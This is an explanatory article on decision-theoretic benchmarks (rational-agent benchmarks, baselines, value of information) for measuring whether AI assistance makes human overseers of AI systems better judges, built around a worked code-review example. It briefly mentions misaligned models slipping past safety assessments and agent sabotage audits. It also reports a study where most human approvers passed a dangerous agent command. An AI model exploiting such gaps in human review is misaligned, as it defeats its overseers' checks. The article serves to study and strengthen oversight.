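# Measuring whether AI assistance makes human overseers better judges: decision-theoretic benchmarks

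## What does an overseer decide, and why can accuracy mislead?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what an AI system produces or does and can correct or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as deliberate work in which someone monitors the system and intervenes when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Many overseers now get help from a second AI system, which might point out a bug in code or list the evidence for a claim. Researchers often test whether this help improves overseers' judgement by counting their correct answers with and without it. Decision-theoretic benchmarks instead compare a person's decisions with the best decisions that the available information allows, and weigh each mistake by how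 much harm it does.

### Overseers and the help they get

An overseer is a person who judges an AI system's output or action and whose judgement has consequences. Raters, for instance, grade or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model on those judgements, so the model can learn the raters' systematic mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, name several training methods that depend on human judgement and write that oversight today "bottoms out" in it.

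Reviewers decide whether a piece of AI work may take effect. For example, a software developer accepts or rejects a proposed change to a program, or approves the commands of an agent, an AI system that plans a task and carries it out with tools. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who oversee agents across several projects under time pressure. Evaluators judge a whole model, auditing it for worrying tendencies before release. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), groups this task with monitoring models during use and investigating incidents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that an overly optimistic safety assessment could put a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developers' intentions) into use before anyone catches the mistake.

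One system can have several overseers. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on a single patient, a system designer watches for a slow decline in the system's performance across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. Some of this work is a legal duty, since Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

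AI assistance is anything an AI system shows the overseer to help with the judgement, even just a flag or a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind and varied how much of its output the raters saw: search results, selected evidence, reasoning, a verdict, a confidence score. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critiques, which are texts that point out flaws, have helped people find faults in summaries and code, though AI critics sometimes report problems that don't exist. In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tests this method on human judges.

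Overseers need AI assistance partly because they have so much to check. The AI developer Anthropic says that its code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year and that reviewers skimmed many changes instead of reading them closely. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that searches each change for bugs, filters out false positives and ranks the rest by severity, though approval is "still a human call".

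The other reason is that the AI may know more than its judge. In the fact-checking study, the AI working alone rated 87.7% of 1,918 test sentences correctly, while the human raters averaged 75.1%. AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a model writing code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Superior knowledge does not make a system safe to leave unsupervised. Current systems solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem*. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge the work of AI systems that know or can do more than they do.

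In its agenda, AISI asks whether raters tend to ignore AI assistance or "follow it slavishly", in each case "relative to optimal", given how accurate the assistant is. A rater who follows an assistant nine times out of ten may be right to do so, or may be deferring on judgements that a person should have made. Nobody can tell which without defining the optimal decision.

### The parts of a decision problem

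Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, supplies the definition. It starts with a table whose rows are the actions open to the person and whose columns are the possible states of the world. Each cell holds the outcome of one action in one state, and a number measures how good or bad that outcome is. According to Thoma's *Decision Theory*, this kind of table became standard after Leonard Savage's work of 1954.

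In a simple example, a reviewer accepts or rejects each code change written by an AI system. Each change is in one of two states, seriously flawed or sound. The payoffs are expressed as losses, so lower is better.

| | Flawed change | Sound change |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 20 | 0 |
| Reject | 0 | 1 |

The unit is arbitrary because only the ratio affects the choice, and here letting a serious flaw through is 20 times as bad as turning away good work.

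The reviewer does not see the state, only signals that bear on it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, therefore supplement the table with an information model, a joint probability distribution over signals and states. It specifies how often each signal occurs with each state. Summing it over the signals gives the prior, the probability of each state before any signal arrives. In the code example, 10% of changes are flawed. An AI assistant flags 80% of the flawed changes and 10% of the sound ones. The reviewer, reading the code unaided, suspects 60% of the flawed changes and 20% of the sound ones.

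The example also assumes that the two signals are independent given the truth. The assistant flags 80% of flawed changes and 10% of sound ones, whether or not the reviewer suspects them. This is a simplification, because people and models often make mistakes on the same items. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of their human raters and those of a model.

A signal is useful because it changes the probability of a flaw. Bayes' rule gives the new probability, the posterior:

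P(flawed | flag) = P(flag | flawed) × P(flawed) / P(flag)

Out of 1,000 changes, 100 are flawed, and the assistant flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 sound ones. So 80 of its 170 flags are correct, and a flag raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 47%. Without a flag, the probability falls to 20 in 830, or 2.4%. The reviewer's own suspicion is a weaker signal. Taken alone, it raises the probability of a flaw to 25%, and its absence lowers the probability to 5.3%.

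With both signals in hand, the reviewer faces one of four situations.

| What the reviewer sees | Flawed, per 1,000 | Sound, per 1,000 | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag and suspicion | 48 | 18 | 73% |
| Flag, no suspicion | 32 | 72 | 31% |
| Suspicion, no flag | 12 | 162 | 6.9% |
| Neither | 8 | 648 | 1.2% |

The reviewer's last step is to accept or reject the change. If *p* is the posterior probability of a flaw, the expected loss is 20*p* from accepting and 1 − *p* from rejecting. The two are equal when *p* is 1/21, about 4.8%. Above that figure the reviewer should reject, even when the change is very probably sound.

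This is common when stakes are unequal. Hullman and colleagues illustrate their definitions with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights that may be late. Booking a flight loses 1 dollar if it is late and earns 50 cents if it is punctual, while declining it earns 80 cents if it is late and loses 50 cents if it is punctual. With those payoffs, declining is the better choice once the chance of a delay exceeds about 36%. A traveller who declines only when a delay is more likely than not will therefore book too often.

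### Counting correct answers

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, whether rejecting a flawed change or accepting a sound one. Because 90% of the changes are sound, a reviewer who accepts everything is 90% accurate but lets through every flaw, for an average loss of 0.10 × 20 = 2.00 per change. A reviewer who follows the assistant, rejecting what it flags and accepting the rest, wrongly accepts 2% of all changes and wrongly rejects 9%. This reviewer is 89% accurate, but the average loss is 0.02 × 20 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.49 per change, about a quarter of the first reviewer's.

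Other rules fare just as strangely.

| Rule | Accuracy | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|
| Reject only if flagged and suspected | 93% | 1.06 |
| Accept everything | 90% | 2.00 |
| Follow the assistant | 89% | 0.49 |
| Reject everything | 10% | 0.90 |

The rule at the top is the most accurate one possible with these two signals, but it leads to a greater loss than rejecting every change unread.

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) write *c* for the loss from a false alarm and 1 − *c* for the loss from a miss, and define regret as the average loss of a set of decisions compared with perfect ones. When *c* is one half, accuracy equals 1 − 2 × regret. Anyone who ranks reviewers by accuracy therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that both errors are equally bad. In criminal sentencing, this would mean treating wrongful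 imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. For the code reviewer, *c* is 1/21, so rejecting a change becomes the better choice once the probability that it is bad reaches 1/21, or about 5%. A reviewer trying to maximize accuracy would wait until the probability reached 50%. A flag alone raises it only to 47%, so without other evidence this reviewer would accept every flagged change and conclude that the assistant is useless.

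Flores and colleagues wrote about software classifiers, but a person who accepts or rejects does the same job. The reliance on accuracy that they criticise is widespread. They surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences with a language model's help, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, with a share above half.

Some engineers already weigh the consequences of each kind of error. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI code reviewer at OpenAI that should raise a possible bug only when the expected saving outweighs the human effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. This formula includes the overseer's time, which the example above leaves out. It also needs numbers that are hard to obtain, and Trębacz and colleagues call their own balance between catching bugs and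 avoiding false alarms "an opinionated guess". People may also dispute the payoffs or be unable to state them, but counting correct answers doesn't avoid that problem, because it gives missed bugs and false alarms equal weight.

The distortion is worst where failures are rare, and in oversight they often are. AISI expects that people who audit AI agents for sabotage might see a stream of cases that is nearly all fine. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so most of the approvals are probably right. Anthropic then hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and among those who had already seen 50 or more requests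 the figure was about 5%. A tester who approves 50 harmless commands and then the dangerous one is still 98% accurate. (An automatic check that Anthropic was promoting blocked 89% of the same commands. A catch rate on its own has the opposite weakness, since a check that blocks everything catches everything.)

Pooling safe and unsafe cases can also hide a drop in accuracy on one kind. Shi and colleagues had raters judge the plans of AI agents. Unaided raters correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for raters with one form of AI help and 84.9% for raters with another. On safe plans, the raters with help did better.

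Besides treating all errors as equally serious, accuracy invites comparison with 100%, which may be out of reach. In the code example, 656 of every 1,000 changes carry neither a flag nor a suspicion, and eight of those are flawed. The reviewer sees nothing that distinguishes these eight from the rest, so more care or training would not help unless it produced a better signal. For this reason, the most accurate rule reaches only 93%, and a reviewer who scores 89% is four points below the best achievable score rather than eleven below a perfect one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore takes as its upper limit the performance of an ideal agent who makes the best use of the same signals.

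Guo and colleagues also object that right-or-wrong scoring ignores the size of mistakes. It gives the same mark to a person who chose badly between two nearly equal options and to one who ignored an obvious difference. Suppose a reviewer working without the assistant finds nothing suspicious in a change and accepts it. The probability of a flaw is 5.3%, and the expected loss is 1.05 for accepting and 0.95 for rejecting, so the choice hardly matters. A second reviewer accepts a change that already looked suspicious and that the assistant has flagged. Here the expected loss is 14.5 for accepting and 0.27 for rejecting. If both changes turn out to be flawed, both reviewers are marked wrong. If both turn out to be sound, both reviewers are marked right, even though the second was reckless.

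## What is the best an overseer could do with the same information?

For each of the four combinations of flag and suspicion, the code reviewer does best by choosing whichever action, accepting or rejecting, leads to the smaller loss. With a loss of 20 for each flawed change accepted and 1 for each sound change rejected, the losses per 1,000 changes are as follows.

| What the reviewer sees | Chance of a flaw | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Better choice |
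|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag and suspicion | 73% | 960 | 18 | Reject |
| Flag, no suspicion | 31% | 640 | 72 | Reject |
| Suspicion, no flag | 6.9% | 240 | 162 | Reject |
| Neither | 1.2% | 160 | 648 | Accept |

The best rule is to reject a change if either the assistant or the reviewer finds fault with it, because the chance of a flaw is above the break-even point of 1/21 in all three of those rows. The smaller figures from each row add up to 18 + 72 + 162 + 160 = 412, or 0.412 per change, compared with 0.49 for following the assistant.

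The reduction in loss relative to the assistant comes entirely from the third row, the 174 changes that the assistant passes and the reviewer suspects. Only 12 of them are flawed, so a reviewer who rejects them all will be wrong more than nine times out of ten. Rejecting them all is still better than accepting them all, because accepting the 12 flawed changes would add 240 to the loss and rejecting the other 162 adds 162.

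This rule is only 74% accurate. It rejects 252 sound changes to stop 92 of the 100 flawed ones. If a team switched to it from simply following the assistant, accuracy would fall by 15 percentage points, but the average loss would fall by 16%.

### The benchmark and two baselines

The figure of 0.412 is the rational benchmark for this problem: the expected payoff of an ideal agent who sees the same signals as the overseer, knows the information model and always picks the best action. In terms of losses,

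benchmark = Σ P(*v*) × min over *a* of E[loss(*a*, *s*) | *v*]

where *v* is a signal, *a* an action and *s* the true state, and the sum runs over all signals. For each signal, the agent works out the expected loss of every action and takes the smallest. The benchmark is the average of those smallest losses, weighted by how often each signal occurs. If the payoffs are gains, the minimum becomes a maximum.

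Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, point out that this limit holds however a person reaches a decision. A reviewer makes some choice, perhaps partly at random, for each combination of signals, and the ideal agent already makes the best choice for each. The limit applies to averages, so a lucky reviewer can beat it over a few dozen changes.

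The no-information baseline is the expected payoff of the best single action taken in every case:

no-information baseline = min over *a* of E[loss(*a*, *s*)]

The code reviewer has only two such policies. Accepting everything has an expected loss of 2.00 and rejecting everything has one of 0.90, so the baseline is 0.90. Its distance from the benchmark, 0.488, is the most that the two signals together can reduce the expected loss. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information this way, as the reduction in expected loss when someone uses a signal optimally. This value cannot be negative, because the ideal agent can ignore the signal.

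A third number answers a more practical question, whether a person and an AI together do better than one of them would alone. The best-single-source baseline is the better of two policies, always following the human's own judgement or always following the AI's:

best-single-source baseline = min(E[loss(human's judgement, *s*)], E[loss(AI's judgement, *s*)])

A reviewer who rejects every change that looks suspicious, and no others, misses 40 flaws and rejects 180 sound changes, for a loss of 0.98 per change. The assistant alone has a lower loss of 0.49, so that is the baseline. Complementary performance means that the pair does better than either alone, which here requires a loss below 0.49. Pairing them can reduce the loss by at most 0.078.

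The reviewer's unaided judgement, at 0.98, is worse than rejecting everything unread. If the assistant had been equally poor, the best-single-source baseline would have been easier to beat than the no-information baseline, and a team could have achieved complementary performance while doing worse than if it had rejected everything. A study should therefore report both baselines. Researchers have used the name "rational baseline" for each, so readers also need to check which one a paper means.

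In their 2024 work on reliance, Guo and colleagues also restrict the ideal agent to adopting either the person's first judgement or the AI's recommendation. This makes no difference in the code example, because the best rule never overrules both. But suppose a missed flaw carried a loss of 100 instead of 20. It would then be worth rejecting even a change with no warning, which has a 1.2% chance of a flaw. An agent free to reject everything would lose 0.90 per change, while one that had to side with either the assistant or the reviewer would lose 1.05. A cautious overseer could therefore beat the narrower benchmark, which is a true limit only where people have to choose between the two opinions.

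### Where the idea comes from

The ideal agent comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), which sets out axioms for consistent choice under uncertainty. Someone who obeys them acts as if they assign a probability to each possible state of the world, update those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

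The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for everyone, whatever their payoffs, in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). An "experiment" here is anything that produces signals about the state. According to QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, one signal is at least as informative as another if every Bayesian decision-maker can do at least as well with it. This is true exactly when someone could produce the weaker signal by adding random noise to the stronger one.

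On its own, the code reviewer's suspicion is equivalent to a noisy copy of this kind. Keeping each of the assistant's flags with probability 5/7 and flagging each unflagged change with probability 1/7 would mark 60% of flawed changes and 20% of sound ones, which are the reviewer's rates. An ideal agent limited to one of the two signals would therefore never do better with the reviewer's, whatever the payoffs. The reviewer is still worth having because the two make their mistakes independently in this example, so both signals together are more informative than the assistant's flag alone.

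*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) turned this theory into a tool for evaluating experiments on charts. Perception researchers had already compared people with an ideal observer, which gives an upper limit. Wu and colleagues added the no-information baseline, so that people's scores could be placed on a scale.

They illustrate it with a decision about salting a car park. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees with equal probability. Salting on a night without frost loses 10 points, and failing to salt on a freezing night loses 100. The chance of frost averages 7.96%, so someone without a chart does best by never salting and has an expected score of −7.96. A chart showing the standard deviation distinguishes four kinds of night, with frost chances from 0.62% to 15.87%. The ideal agent salts on the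 two riskier kinds and scores −5.69. A chart of the mean alone leaves the score at −7.96, since the mean never changes. An experimenter comparing the two charts would find a difference however well people could read them, because only one contains information that helps with the decision.

In 2024, Guo and colleagues applied the framework to AI advice. In their version, the signals are the case itself, the person's first judgement and the AI's recommendation, and the baseline is the person or the AI, whichever performs better.

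### Placing people on the scale

Once the analyst has a baseline and a benchmark, observed performance fits between them:

score = (baseline cost − observed cost) / (baseline cost − benchmark cost)

A score of 0 means people did as well as the baseline, and a score of 1 means they did as well as the ideal agent. The simple rules for code review score as follows.

| Rule | Accuracy | Cost per change | Score from no information | Score from best single source |
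|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject on a flag or a suspicion | 74% | 0.412 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow the assistant | 89% | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Reject everything | 10% | 0.90 | 0 | −5.3 |
| Follow the reviewer's suspicion | 78% | 0.98 | −0.16 | −6.3 |
| Reject only on both | 93% | 1.06 | −0.32 | −7.3 |
| Accept everything | 90% | 2.00 | −2.25 | −19.4 |

The same scale lets us compare improvements even when losses are measured in different units. For example, a new display that cut a team's average loss from 0.60 to 0.55 would close about a tenth of the gap between the no-information baseline and the benchmark.

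A score below 0 on the no-information scale means that a fixed action would have done better. Wu and colleagues conclude that such a score gives no evidence that people got anything useful from what they saw. It also doesn't prove that they learned nothing. The reviewer who acts on suspicion alone scores −0.16 and still tells flawed changes from sound ones far better than chance. This reviewer scores below 0 because they accept unsuspicious changes that are, at these payoffs, slightly too risky. A score above 0, in a large enough sample, does show that people used some of the information. Wu and colleagues therefore prefer the best fixed action to random guessing as a baseline, since someone who never looked at the screen could easily beat a random guesser.

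On the best-single-source scale, a score below 0 means that the organisation would have done better to let one party decide alone. It doesn't measure whether the person paid attention. Someone who copies the assistant scores 0 on this scale and 0.84 on the other, so a headline such as "people achieved 84% of the possible gain" is hard to interpret without knowing which baseline the analyst chose.

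Scores also become unstable when the baseline and the benchmark are close together. In the code example, the best rule reduces the loss by 0.078 per change compared with following the assistant, but most of that reduction comes from avoiding rare misses with large losses. Testing both rules on the same 1,000 changes would give a standard error of about 0.07 for the difference, nearly as large as the difference. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *A rational agent framework for improving visualization experiments*, recommends computing the gap before recruiting participants. If the information is worth little to the ideal agent, the study is "dead in the water". One display may still beat another, but only because people use the other one badly.

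### Estimating the benchmark from data

The information model is given in the code example, but a real analyst has only a record of past cases. Guo and colleagues explain the procedure with an imaginary experiment in which 200 people each predict whether 20 defendants will be rearrested, first unaided and then with an AI's recommendation. Each of the resulting 4,000 rows contains a defendant's profile, the person's first judgement, the AI's recommendation, the person's final decision and the true outcome.

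To compute the baselines, the analyst only has to average payoffs over all 4,000 rows. The best-single-source baseline is the higher of the averages that the first judgements and the AI's recommendations would have earned. The no-information baseline is the highest average that any fixed action would have earned.

The direct way to estimate the benchmark, called the plug-in estimate, treats the sample as if it were the true information model. The analyst counts how often each state occurs with each signal, turns the counts into posterior probabilities, picks the best action for each signal and averages the payoffs over the sample.

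The plug-in rule works well when there are few signals and each occurs often, but it slightly overstates the ideal agent's performance because the analyst chooses the actions using the same data used to score them. With only 100 code changes, for example, there would be about a 30% chance that the sample included no flawed changes with a suspicion and no flag. The rule would then accept every change with a suspicion and no flag and record no loss on them, although the right policy is to reject them.

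With free text or images, the plug-in estimate can make the "ideal agent" look perfect. If the signal includes the code itself, for example, every change is a unique signal with one outcome, so the estimated probability of a flaw is either 0 or 1. The agent then gets every case right because it has in effect memorised the answers. If it may only choose between the human's judgement and the AI's, it still fails when both are wrong. In the code example, such an agent would lose 0.178 per change, less than half the 0.412 achievable with the flag and the suspicion. Some of that difference might be real, since the code contains clues that neither the flag nor the suspicion captures, but the plug-in estimate cannot show how much. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the estimate as an upper bound on performance.

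For a lower bound, they group similar signals and compute the benchmark as if the agent saw only the group. An ideal agent with the full signal could always ignore the details within each group, so grouping can never improve the expected payoff. How much it reduces the payoff depends on which signals are grouped. Merging "flag, no suspicion" with "suspicion, no flag" leaves the expected loss unchanged, because the best action is the same for both. Merging "suspicion, no flag" with "neither" raises the expected loss from 0.412 to 0.49, because the agent must then treat risky and safe changes alike.

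More groups bring the estimate closer to the true benchmark, but they also bring back the memorising. Cross-validation keeps this in check by scoring the rule on cases that played no part in building it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give a version of the procedure:

1. Split the data at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Group the signals with a clustering algorithm, trying many different numbers of groups (for example, from 50 to 500).
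3. For each number of groups, estimate the probability of each state within each group from the training half, and choose the best action for each group.
4. Score those actions on both halves, and discard any grouping whose training score exceeds its test score by 0.01 or more.
5. Keep the best-performing grouping that remains.

They applied this procedure to hospital records and chest X-rays, with a simplified decision about whether to perform a biopsy. The ideal agent scored about 25% higher with the patient's information than without it. Because step 5 picks a winner partly by its results on the test half, the winner's score can still be slightly too high. An analyst with enough data could remove this bias by scoring the winner on a third, untouched portion.

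Instead of grouping, an analyst can train a statistical model to predict the state from the signals and then take the best action under its predictions. Guo, Wu and colleagues did this in 2025, comparing linear regression, gradient boosting and neural networks as predictors. They warn that the model needs cross-validation and a check that its probabilities are right on average, since the agent treats them as true posteriors. On fresh data, this method also gives a lower bound on the best achievable performance, because an ideal agent could choose its actions the same way.

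Lastly, the analyst needs to know how much the estimates might change with a different sample. Guo and colleagues measure this with the bootstrap. They draw rows at random from the data, allowing repeats, then recompute the baseline, the benchmark and people's performance. They do this many times and use the spread of the results as the measure of uncertainty. The bootstrap does not correct overfitting. When every signal is unique, an agent that is free to take any action gets a perfect score in every resample, so the interval around the benchmark is very narrow but centered on the wrong value. The rows are also not independent, because each person contributes 20 of them. Wu and colleagues usually estimate people's performance with a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and for the order of the tasks.

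Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments, and it changed how they read the results. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone under every kind of assistance, and the benchmark was barely better than the AI. People's own judgements added so little that the study could hardly have found complementary performance. Bansal and colleagues had chosen an AI about as good as their participants at law-school admission questions. The human-AI pairs beat the best single source but captured only a small part of the available gain. In Fogliato and colleagues' study of rearrest predictions, people performed about equally well whether they saw the AI's advice at once or only after making their own prediction. The baseline was slightly higher for those who saw it at once, so the people who predicted first did better relative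 to what was possible.

The main figures in this reanalysis come from the overfitted upper bound, which exaggerates how far people fell short, but Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they grouped the signals.

### People are not Bayesian

The ideal agent is a benchmark for judging how well overseers perform, not a prediction of what they do. It would be a poor model for that purpose, since psychologists have documented many ways in which people depart from Bayes' rule, and no code reviewer multiplies probabilities before clicking "accept". Hullman describes the aim as "constructing upper bounds", and Hullman and colleagues list as a common misunderstanding the belief that the method expects people to be rational. Similarly, a physicist can judge a real engine against the theoretical maximum efficiency without believing that any engine reaches it.

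The benchmark helps show whether a team of reviewers needs better signals or better use of the ones it has, even if no team reaches it. Suppose the team's average loss is 0.60 per change. If the benchmark is 0.58, the team needs better signals, because training the reviewers to weigh the existing ones would reduce the loss by at most 0.02. If the benchmark is 0.412, the existing signals contain enough information to do much better, and the next step is to find out why the team falls short. For instance, the reviewers may trust the assistant too much overall, or trust it on the wrong changes.

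A more serious difficulty is that the ideal agent knows the information model, including the assistant's error rates. Few overseers know these rates, particularly when the assistant is new or the task has changed. Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that without this knowledge, even a rational person may gain nothing from the assistant.

In their basic model, a person and an AI each make a noisy estimate of the same quantity. The person knows how accurate their own estimates are and how the two sets of estimates move together, but has only a lower limit for how closely the AI's estimates track the truth. Byun and Wilder ask when the person can use the AI's estimate and be sure of doing no worse than before, with an improvement in at least some of the possible cases. The answer is a single inequality:

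γ < δ × *h*

Here δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth that the person considers possible, γ is the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and *h* is the share of the variation in the person's own estimates that is error. If the errors are unrelated or tend to cancel, γ is zero or negative and any positive δ is enough. If the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, the person can safely use the AI only when the AI is known to be good enough or the person's own estimates are bad enough. Someone who knew the information model could gain from any AI estimate that wasn't redundant.

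Byun and Wilder then compared people's and language models' errors on forecasting and social-science questions and found them positively correlated, which is the difficult case. Asking the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. A reviewer could therefore miss the benchmark of 0.412 because of sensible caution about an unfamiliar assistant. The shortfall is real whatever its cause, but if the cause is caution, the remedy is to tell the reviewer how reliable the assistant is.

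The benchmark is also subject to a limit that Savage placed on the theory. *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts that he held it to be valid only in a "small world", where one can always work through the consequences in advance. The code example is a very small world, with two states and two actions. A real code change might work perfectly and still violate a software licence, or open a type of security hole that nobody has seen before. The ideal agent is the best only at the problem the analyst wrote down, so an overseer who scores badly may be attending to something the analyst left out. Hullman and colleagues reply that anyone who rejects the Bayesian standard should defend another with equal rigour. That is a fair demand, but it does not fix a benchmark that omits a relevant state.

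### What the overseer knows and the analyst does not

The upper limit holds only for overseers who see the same signals as the ideal agent, and overseers often know things that aren't in the data. Suppose the reviewer remembers that one module caused a failure last week and rejects 14 changes that touch it, although the record shows no flag or suspicion for any of them. Four of the changes are flawed. Rejecting all 14 saves 80 on the missed flaws and loses 10 on the sound changes, which lowers the cost from 0.412 to 0.342 per change. The reviewer then scores 1.14 on the no-information scale, which is higher than the ideal agent's score.

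A score above 1 alerts the analyst that the reviewer may have private knowledge the benchmark leaves out. The problem is harder to notice when a reviewer has private knowledge but uses it badly. That reviewer may score 0.9 and look nearly perfect, even though a benchmark that included the private knowledge would be much higher.

Hullman and colleagues recommend including the person's knowledge in the information model by collecting their independent judgement before they see the AI's advice. In the code example, this judgement is the reviewer's suspicion. Guo, Ustun and Hullman turn this idea into a test in which the analyst computes the benchmark from the recorded features alone, then again with people's unaided decisions added as a signal. If the second figure is better, those decisions contain information that the features lack, and the analyst should use the second figure as the limit.

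This only partly fixes the problem. A yes-or-no decision shows only which side of the threshold a reviewer's belief fell on, so a reviewer who is nearly certain of a flaw looks the same in the data as one with a faint doubt. Asking for a probability recovers more of that belief. A first judgement also cannot reflect what the reviewer notices on a second reading of the code. And if the reviewer has already seen the assistant's flag, their judgement may not be fully independent.

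Grouped signals create the same problem in a milder form. Reviewers read the whole change, while the ideal agent sees only the change's cluster, so people can legitimately beat that agent. Guo, Ustun and Hullman advise giving participants the same grouped signals, which would make the agent's score an upper limit again. That is difficult with code because a reviewer can hardly judge a change from a description of its cluster. For tasks like this, the grouped figure is only a lower bound on the true benchmark, so a team that reaches it may still have room to improve.

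## How much can AI help add to what the overseer already knows?

An ideal agent that sees both the assistant's flag and the reviewer's suspicion cuts the average loss per code change from 0.90 to 0.412. The share of that reduction due to each signal depends on what else the agent can see.

### What a signal is worth

With payoffs expressed as losses, the value of information is

value of *V* = *L*(nothing) − *L*(*V*)

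where *L*(*V*) is the ideal agent's expected loss with signal *V*, and *L*(nothing) is the no-information baseline.

| What the ideal agent sees | Best rule | Loss per change | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reject everything | 0.90 | 0 |
| The reviewer's suspicion | Reject everything | 0.90 | 0 |
| The assistant's flag | Reject if flagged | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Both | Reject on a flag or a suspicion | 0.412 | 0.488 |

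A signal has value only if it sometimes affects what the agent does, and the reviewer's suspicion alone never does. Even an unsuspicious change has a 5.3% chance of a flaw, which is slightly too risky to accept, so the agent rejects the change whether or not the reviewer is suspicious.

When used with the assistant, the suspicion does affect the agent's action. An unflagged change has a 2.4% chance of a flaw, and the agent would accept it. A suspicion raises that chance to 6.9%, so the agent rejects the change. This saves 0.49 − 0.412 = 0.078 per change.

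The pattern reverses with different stakes. If a missed flaw lost 10 instead of 20, the break-even point would be 9.1%. The suspicion alone would then be worth 0.32, because unsuspicious changes would be safe enough to accept. It would add no value once the agent had the assistant, because even a suspicious change would be safe enough to accept if the assistant had passed it.

Guo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the state depends on whether two random bits match, so either bit alone leaves the odds at 50:50, while both together determine the state. To divide the credit between signals, they use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each signal adds to every combination of the others. In the code example, the suspicion adds 0 alone and 0.078 when combined with the flag, so its share is 0.039. The flag's share is 0.449.

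### What a signal adds to past decisions

An analyst seldom knows what an overseer noticed, only what they decided. In 2024, Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, proposed treating the decisions themselves as a signal. Their reasoning was that any information a person uses should eventually show up as variation in what that person decides. The complementary information value of a new signal *V* over past decisions *D* is then

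complementary value = *L*(*D*) − *L*(*D* and *V*)

Guo and colleagues estimate how much a new signal could add by training one predictive model on the decisions alone and another on the decisions plus the signal, then averaging the difference in the ideal agent's payoff.

The same calculation can measure what the assistant adds to the reviewer or what the reviewer adds to the assistant. Adding the assistant's flag to the reviewer's past verdicts is worth 0.90 − 0.412 = 0.488, more than the 0.41 the flag is worth alone. The 0.488 is relevant to deciding whether to buy the assistant. Adding the reviewer's verdicts to the assistant's flags is worth 0.078, which is relevant to deciding whether to keep the reviewer once the assistant is in place.

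A signal's complementary value may be low because the signal has nothing to do with the truth or because the person is already using it. Measuring the signal's value on its own shows which is the case.

The calculation starts from *L*(*D*), the loss an ideal agent would incur by acting on the reviewer's verdicts, which is 0.90 per change. A reviewer who acts on suspicion loses 0.98. Responding better to the verdicts would recover the 0.08 difference without any AI, so complementary value excludes it. It can also count something the reviewer partly knew as the AI's contribution, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't record faint doubts.

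Guo and colleagues applied the method to a study by Groh and colleagues, in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. Each person stated a probability, saw the prediction of a model that was about 65% accurate, and could then revise their answer. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's first judgements contained about 15%. Their revised judgements contained about 30%, less than half as much as the AI predictions they had just seen.

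The same analysis can show which clues people miss. Using the flicker of a face in the video as a clue would have improved people's unaided judgements considerably, while the AI's predictions already reflected most of the information in it. People who saw the AI's prediction made only slightly better use of this clue, perhaps because the prediction was a bare number and nothing drew their attention to the flicker. Another of the seven clues was whether the video showed a person with dark skin, and people's judgements reflected it more than the AI's predictions did. Under this method, any clue that predicts the truth in the data counts as useful, whether or not it is a good reason for a decision.

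### The most accurate assistant may not be the most useful

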